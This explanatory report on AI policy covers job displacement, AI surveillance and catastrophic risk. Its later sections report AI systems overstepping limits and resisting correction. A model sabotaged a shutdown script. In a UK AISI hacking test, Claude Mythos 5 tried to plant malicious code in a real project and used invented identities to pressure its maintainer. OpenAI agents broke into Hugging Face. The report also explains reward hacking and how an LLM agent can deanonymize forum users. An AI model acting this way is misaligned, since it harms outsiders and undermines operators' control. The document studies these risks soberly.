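Retraining has support from both US parties. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining for people displaced by AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Xinhua that Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, would probably expand education and training and propose new incentives for creating jobs.

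The evidence for retraining is mixed. The research firm Mathematica ran a randomised trial of federal employment programmes with more than 34,000 people. Individual help from staff raised participants' earnings, but adding money for courses did not clearly raise them further within 30 months. Programmes that train people for a particular industry, screen applicants and work closely with employers have done better, raising earnings by more than a tenth in several randomised trials. Those trials mostly involved low-paid workers, so the results may not apply to a laid-off accountant. AI may also automate the job someone trains for before the course pays off.

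*Wage insurance* pays people who take a new job at lower pay. A US scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to $10,000. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age cutoff. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. They estimated that the scheme paid for itself through extra tax and lower benefit payments. An earlier Canadian trial found only a small effect on how quickly people went back to work. The US scheme never covered jobs lost to software, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

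### Bargaining and taxes

Unions can negotiate over automation before it happens. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike ended with a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. That year, hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won advance notice of new technology and severance pay if it eliminates their jobs. Such terms can suit a workplace better than any general law, but only about 6% of US private-sector employees belong to a union. Contracts also tend to protect existing members. A firm that promises not to dismiss anyone may save money by hiring fewer newcomers, the people already losing out.

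Tax policy affects whether firms prefer workers or machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. In July 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, which helps keep the tax on equipment low. Three months later, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. Such a tax would have to define the software it covers, but the same chatbot may replace one employee and make another more productive. In one economic model, taxing robots makes sense only temporarily, while people who are too old to change occupation are still working.

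Governments can instead make young workers cheaper to hire. Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden roughly halved the payroll tax that employers pay on them. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. This approach fits the American evidence better than extra unemployment benefits would, and it would help even if AI is not the main cause of weak hiring. Its main drawback is that the government also subsidises many workers whom firms would have hired anyway.

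### Slow adoption, or soften the blow?

People who want to slow adoption argue that workers can't adapt as fast as companies can buy software. A 50-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job may never regain her old salary, and the help available to her is patchy. They also worry that if every firm leaves routine work to AI, junior staff won't learn by doing it, and there may be too few experienced people in ten years. No single firm has much reason to keep training junior staff, because rivals can hire them away. Some also fear that people will lose political influence if governments no longer depend on their work.

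Opponents reply that slowing adoption would also delay cheaper services and better products for everyone else. Delays are hard to limit to harmful uses, since the same tool can put one person out of work and help another find a job. They think governments should let the technology spread and use some of the gains to compensate those who lose out.

Self-driving lorries are easier to regulate than chatbots, because a rule can require a human on board. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times. Sanders has proposed a much broader measure, a moratorium on new data centres, partly to give lawmakers time to protect workers. In the short run, a moratorium could reduce employment. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, although this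 work ends when the buildings are finished.

The evidence so far favours compensating people harmed by AI over slowing AI down generally, because overall displacement is small and the harm is concentrated among people whom a well-designed hiring subsidy could reach. But for compensation to work, the programmes must be in place before people need them, and that need may arise suddenly. Goldman expects AI to displace up to 9% of US workers eventually, with most layoffs coming in recessions. Clerical and other routine jobs disappeared this way in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back.

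Some people doubt that losses on this scale are coming. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, says people are spending less time on the core of their work and more on supervising and checking. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame.

### Signs of economy-wide displacement

No single statistic would settle the question. Unemployment can fall because people have given up looking for work, and payrolls can shrink because there are fewer immigrants. Several changes together would be much stronger evidence:

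- Experienced workers in exposed occupations start losing their jobs, instead of only newcomers failing to find them.
- The gap between exposed and other occupations becomes as clear in national surveys as it is in ADP's records.
- Firms that adopt AI cut staff compared with similar firms that do not, and the people who leave fail to find comparable work elsewhere.
- The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job falls for several quarters while output per hour rises quickly.

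There may be early signs of faster productivity growth. In the three US industries that use AI most, the trend rate has risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022, according to an analysis quoted in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026). But output per worker also rises when a firm cuts staff without producing more, so the figure needs to be read alongside total output.

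A recession would make this evidence harder to interpret, because young workers in these industries also lost ground in earlier recessions. The recovery would be a better test, because if hiring in exposed occupations stayed low while the rest of the economy improved, a temporary slump would no longer be a good explanation.

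## What does AI add to surveillance, and what limits it?

A face-matching system that makes fewer mistakes will get fewer innocent people stopped, but it will also be more useful to a government that wants to track its critics. Surveillance differs in this respect from chatbots, which mislead fewer people when they make fewer mistakes, and from hiring tools, which turn away fewer good applicants when they are more accurate.

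### Five steps, and which have become cheap

Surveillance usually takes five steps. Someone collects data, identifies the people in it, links it to other records about them, infers something that no single record shows, and acts on the result. At the Nanchang concert, cameras recorded people's faces, software identified a wanted man, and police arrested him.

Before recent advances in AI, cameras, phones and websites had already made it cheap to collect data about people. The other steps in surveillance still needed a lot of staff, and that expense protected most people from being watched closely.

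| Step | How people did it | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Installing cameras, requesting records | Software can gather billions of photographs from the web |
| Identification | An officer looks out for faces from a briefing | Software compares every passing face with thousands of others |
| Linking | An investigator looks for one person in separate files | A language model can match accounts that share no name |
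| Inference | An analyst reads messages and takes notes | A language model reads and summarises them |
| Action | Officers question or arrest someone | Mostly unchanged, though a phone app can tell an officer whom to stop |

To match faces in live video, software turns each face into a list of numbers. It is designed to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. The software compares each list with those for the faces on a *watchlist* and alerts an officer if any pair is similar enough. Police can set a stricter threshold to get fewer false alerts, but they will miss more of the people they are looking for.

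AI saves just as much on reading. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 3,300 hours, almost two working years, to read a million 50-word messages. If a small language model cost 20 cents per million words, it could read them all for $10.

### Naming an anonymous writer

Many people write online under a pseudonym and assume that nobody will bother to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do it. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of what remained to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave up on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or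 roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

In a second test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. When they set their system to report only matches that were 99% likely to be right, it found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. People who write more are easier to find. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, a similar system linked 3% of those who mentioned one film in both and 48% of those who mentioned at least ten.

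A careful whistleblower would probably be much harder to identify than these forum users, who had chosen to make their names public. In a more realistic test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some details. It appeared to identify 9, although the researchers could check those names only by hand.

A skilled investigator could already have found many of these people, so AI mainly lowers the price of finding them. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI developers can prevent such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

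### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and 10 of them are wanted. The system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are right: 9/(9 + 100) ≈ 8%

The system wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent passers-by, but about 11 in 12 alerts still point to the wrong person because so few people in the crowd are wanted. The share of wrong alerts drops quickly as the false-match rate falls.

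| False-match rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.0004% | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

The last row uses roughly the rate that London's police report from real use.

False matches also increase with the size of the watchlist. If the software wrongly matched two faces once in every ten million comparisons, a watchlist of 10,000 faces would produce the 0.1% rate in the example. Searching 1.2 billion images for one face would produce about 120 false matches.

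A false face-recognition match can put someone in jail. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after such a match. Prosecutors dropped the case when he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed him to sue the detective. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy treated a match as only a lead.

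A more accurate system might have spared Osorio, but greater accuracy doesn't help people who object to being scanned at all. If the system made no errors, the same cameras could identify everyone at a protest. Errors give the public some protection, because police who have to check 11 false alerts for every true one can't use the system very widely. A law that only required greater accuracy would therefore reduce wrongful stops but also make mass surveillance more practical.

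### Police cameras in London

The public-safety case is that these tools find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has published the most detailed figures in Britain. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including rape suspects. Total arrests since the Met began using the technology have now passed 2,100.

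The Metropolitan Police also reports few errors, with 12 false alerts in a year when more than three million faces passed its cameras. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives a figure of 10 for the slightly different period covered by the annual report, and none of those alerts led to an arrest. Eight of the 10 people were Black. Even if half the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of 10 only about once in 18 times. That is a good reason to investigate, though 10 cases are too few to measure any bias.

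These figures show that the cameras find wanted people, but it is less clear whether they reduce crime. For six months in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police used cameras mounted on posts or buildings instead of vans. It reported more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. But crime might have fallen anyway, or it might have fallen because more officers were on the streets to respond to alerts. Comparing Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras would be a better test.

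The loss of privacy is also hard to weigh. The Met scans roughly 3,000 faces for each arrest, but its policy is to delete data almost immediately for people who don't match. People who trust the police to follow that policy may think the arrests justify the scanning, but those who worry about whom a future government might put on the watchlist probably won't.

Britain has no act of parliament specifically for live face recognition. Police rely on their general powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In 2026 London's Metropolitan Police defeated a court challenge to its own policy. It has since begun a trial that gives 100 officers face recognition on their phones, according to *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…*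 (2026) in the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest.

### Warrants, data protection and bans

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police often need a *warrant*, a judge's permission based on evidence, before they search. This rule works best when police are collecting information, but it gives little protection to a face anyone in the street can see. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But government agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

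European data protection law also has a *purpose limitation* rule, under which an organisation that collects data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one. A shop that films customers to deter thieves could not simply sell the footage to a company that builds face databases. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, although some states have their own. Illinois, for example, lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent.

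The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some uses outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited:

- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using face or other body data to infer someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation
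- scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm
- identifying people at a distance in public places, in real time, for law enforcement

The last ban has three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific, imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder and rape. The country must have passed a law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each case beforehand. In urgent cases, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. The man in Nanchang was reportedly wanted for economic crimes, which are not on the list, so European police could not have scanned the concert for him.

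The ban has large gaps. It does not cover police searches of recorded video, which the Act treats as high-risk and regulates less strictly. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Clearview AI, an American company, shows how hard such limits are to enforce across borders. It copied billions of faces from websites and sells searches of them to police. Britain's data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and government agencies, but a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview took its challenge to the Court of Appeal in October 2026, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its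 business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview a total of more than €90 million, but the fines are hard to collect because the company has no office in Europe. Courts in three Canadian provinces ruled against it in 2026, most recently in Alberta (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). In the United States, an appeals court threw out a court-approved settlement that would have given people in Clearview's database a stake in the company, partly because the benefits were "meager" (Law360, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*). Clearview is still in business more than four years after the British fine.

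### Face scans by US immigration agents

Clearview's customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people. ICE signed a contract with the company in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Agents from ICE and other parts of the Department of Homeland Security also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases holding more than 1.2 billion images. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used it on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

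People can't opt out, and the government keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group. The app can suggest who someone might be but can't verify it, according to beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. EPIC says agents still treat a match as proof of immigration status, although the department's last known policy barred them from acting on a match alone. In Florence, too, a sensible policy allegedly failed because an officer ignored it. A court could at least hear that case, whereas a citizen whom an agent scans and releases may never learn what the app recorded.

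Face recognition is only one part of ICE's system. In April 2025 the agency gave the software company Palantir $30 million to build a surveillance platform called ImmigrationOS. Tim Cushing of the blog Techdirt describes a leaked document that lists dozens of other tools, including smartphone location data. Many of these records reveal little on their own, so much of the intrusion comes from linking them.

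### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could limit this kind of linking through its contracts. The US Defense Department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Sean Parnell, the Department of War's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).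 The two men may have meant different things by "surveillance". If buying the records is legal, a contract that allows every lawful use probably also allows the department to analyse them.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation intended for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts and barred its other contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

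OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the next day. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but critics thought this was too loose. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes wording added on 2 March that forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans in the United States. The new terms cover data bought from brokers, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software and can end the contract if the department breaks its terms.

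These are real restrictions, but much depends on the word "intentionally". Suppose analysts use the system to search for a foreign spy and it compiles files on thousands of Americans along the way. The department could argue it had not intended to monitor them. Outsiders would struggle to find out about this because the work is classified.

The courts have split over Anthropic's treatment. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the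 case. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks it will probably agree.

Neither ruling settles what the government may do with Americans' data. A company's terms bind only its own customers, and the department found another supplier within a day. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract, so they normally can't enforce it. Companies can also weaken their terms when they need the business.

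There is also a democratic objection to company limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan properly if an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A contractor that nobody elected could also set the wrong limits. But that is an argument for Congress to set them, which it has not done so far. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. TechRadar reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, welcomed his company's revised contract but said that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

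## What makes catastrophic and existential risk a different kind of problem?

Laws on catastrophic and existential risk have to work before the harm happens, because compensation afterwards would be impossible. Alain Vizcay Osorio could sue the detective who arrested him, and Anthropic could pay the authors whose books it had pirated. But no company could pay for a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. Legislators therefore have to judge the danger from much smaller events.

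A catastrophe could come about directly in two ways. People could use AI to cause mass harm, or an AI system could pursue aims that its makers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call these routes misuse and misalignment, and separate them to show where someone could intervene. (Some researchers also describe slower routes, in which many small losses of human influence add up, and experts disagree widely about how likely any of them is.)

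### People using AI to cause mass harm

The usual example of misuse is a biological weapon, and several things would have to happen for an attack to succeed. Someone has to want to cause mass death. An AI model has to give them *uplift*, meaning help beyond what they could get from a search engine or textbook. The model's safeguards have to fail, or the attacker has to find a model without any. The attacker then has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and public-health services have to fail to contain the outbreak.

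Some people have the motive to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. In 1995 it instead used nerve gas to kill more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway. Grey and Segerie worry that one determined person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts.

The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. Halving any one of these chances halves the total, so a government can reduce the risk through laboratories and hospitals as well as through AI models. The overall risk also depends on the number of attempts. If AI let ten times as many people try, halving the chance of one step would still leave the overall risk about five times as high as before.

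A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so a model's help could lead to harm more directly. It is harder to see how a cyberattack would kill millions of people, but one on power or water supplies could easily pass California's threshold for a catastrophe.

### AI systems that resist correction

Developers train a model by rewarding results that score well rather than by programming its aims directly. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to get high scores without achieving the intended goal.

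That fault is usually just a nuisance. To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to work for long periods without a person approving each step, and resist correction. It could resist without malice or consciousness. An agent can't finish a task after someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown could help with almost any aim. The system would also need the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it, and access to something that could do enormous damage.

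For both routes, the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the last ones.

| Route | Premise | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Some people want to cause mass death | Strong: past attacks and attempts |
| Misuse | A model gives them significant extra help | Mixed: no significant effect for novices using mid-2025 models |
| Misuse | They get past its safeguards | Strong: researchers have repeatedly done so |
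| Misuse | They complete the practical work, and defences fail | No known case involving AI |
| Loss of control | Models carry out long tasks alone | Strong: companies already use them this way |
| Loss of control | Models pursue aims by means nobody intended | Strong, mainly from tests |
| Loss of control | Models resist correction | Limited: o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs |
| Loss of control | People cannot stop them | None |

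### A test that reached real people

Some of the clearest evidence on unintended behaviour comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 its staff tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. One involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

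In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. To complete the exercise, it used methods that its operators did not want. AISI had made this easier by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to complete within the rules, but the model misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were correct.

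The model might have thought the people it was deceiving were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the exercise in a closed environment. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

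Confusion is a better excuse for Claude's behavior in four earlier incidents that Anthropic has described. In those tests Claude was doing an outside evaluator's exercise and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

The AISI test supports the premise that a current model may cause harm in pursuit of an ordinary task. Its result of 9 runs out of 43 does not show how often this would happen with the filters on or in everyday use. The model also did not try to gain lasting power or prevent its operators from ending the test. AISI (2026) still considers the failure relevant outside the laboratory, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

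### Novices in a laboratory

For misuse, however, the best direct test of uplift did not show that AI helped. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, then measured how many could complete a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

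This is stronger evidence than the 2023 MIT exercise provided, because that exercise involved no laboratory work. It suggests that good written advice doesn't quickly make a beginner a competent technician, and supports Guha and colleagues' case for tighter control of laboratories and materials.

But the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. Only about nine people in total completed the whole set, too few for a precise comparison. When the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who need different help, and about the much stronger models that developers have released since mid-2025.

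### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how quickly this kind of evidence goes out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

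The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

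If the central estimate is right, as much progress now happens during a three-month safety study as used to happen in six months. This supports the argument that testing could fall behind. It doesn't show that Anthropic's models are dangerous or that they can improve themselves without people. METR found that the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. Scores on well-specified tasks may also overstate progress on messier work. Short accounts such as AP (2026) leave out this limit and report simply that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast.

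Outsiders can't check the estimate either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on the judgement of one small group that the company chose to give access to.

### Why lawsuits deter too little

Even with perfect evidence, the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak to deter a company that could not pay for all the damage it might cause. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and it is most extreme for catastrophic and existential risks.

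Suppose that releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, a court can't take more than that, so the developer's expected payment is at most 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion. The expected payment stops rising once the damage exceeds the developer's worth.

| Damage if it happens | Expected loss at a 1% chance | Most a $1 trillion developer can expect to pay | Share of the loss |
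|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

Suppose a $20 billion precaution would halve the chance of the $10 trillion disaster. It would save society $50 billion on average, so it would be worth buying. But it would cut the developer's expected payment by only $5 billion, so a company that thought only about lawsuits would refuse to buy it.

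The real incentive is probably even weaker, because claimants would have to prove that a particular model contributed to the disaster, and the developer's shares might be worth very little by the time they won. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a developer's model causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. The developer would then pay for some of the risk while it still had money. This would require a smaller harm to happen first and a jury to estimate how much worse it could have been. In the AISI incident, the malicious code caused almost no damage to sue over.

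Courts also usually learn from each case, as aviation regulators learn from each crash. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody could learn this way from an existential catastrophe, because there would be no second attempt. The developer's own staff would be among the victims, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But a company that expects its rivals to take the same risk may think it gains little safety by holding back alone.

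### Rules before release

Preventing catastrophe therefore relies on rules that apply before any harm occurs. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Tests before release show whether a model has reached the threshold. Incident reports reveal near misses, outside auditors check the developer's claims, and *pacing* slows development so that the other measures can keep up.

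Thresholds are useful only if someone applies them honestly, and it can be difficult to judge whether a model has crossed one. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

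California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves most of these judgements to developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish information about each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers.

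Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act allows officials to stop a release. The New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties to California's, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company. The laws probably do more by exposing broken promises than by threatening penalties. Amodei's company supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, but he now considers transparency insufficient and wants testing like that required of aircraft.

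The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires more of the developers that sign it. In particular, they must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable, test their most capable models against it and normally bring in outside evaluators. The code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding. It allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

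However, Europe's duty to report incidents would probably miss a failed attack like the one in AISI's test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers events that lead to harm, such as deaths or serious damage to property. LawAI adds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Near misses are the safest way to learn about catastrophic risk, so a rule that leaves them out is badly suited to that risk.

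President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms have since become more specific. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

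| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside checks | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Not required | No |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Not required | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties | Normally required | Yes, under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors chosen by the companies | No |
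| Amodei's proposals | Not law | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside companies | Yes |

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly, because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out principles for legislation. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

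Under the proposed rules described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block training, internal use or release. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.

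The most novel part is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Amodei also wants rules on how fast the whole industry advances, because a single company that ignored voluntary limits could endanger everyone.

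The power to block internal use would close the gap left by licences that apply only at release. AISI's test and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show that a model can act on the outside world before it becomes a product. The benefit of a waiting period is less clear, because evaluators would have time to look for faults but might not find any.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He means that a successful company is asking for rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The objection has some merit, and Guha and colleagues expected the same value conflict from licensing. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as California did with its revenue limit, though a small company could then build a dangerous model outside the rules. Whether the tests would work does not depend on Amodei's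 motives.

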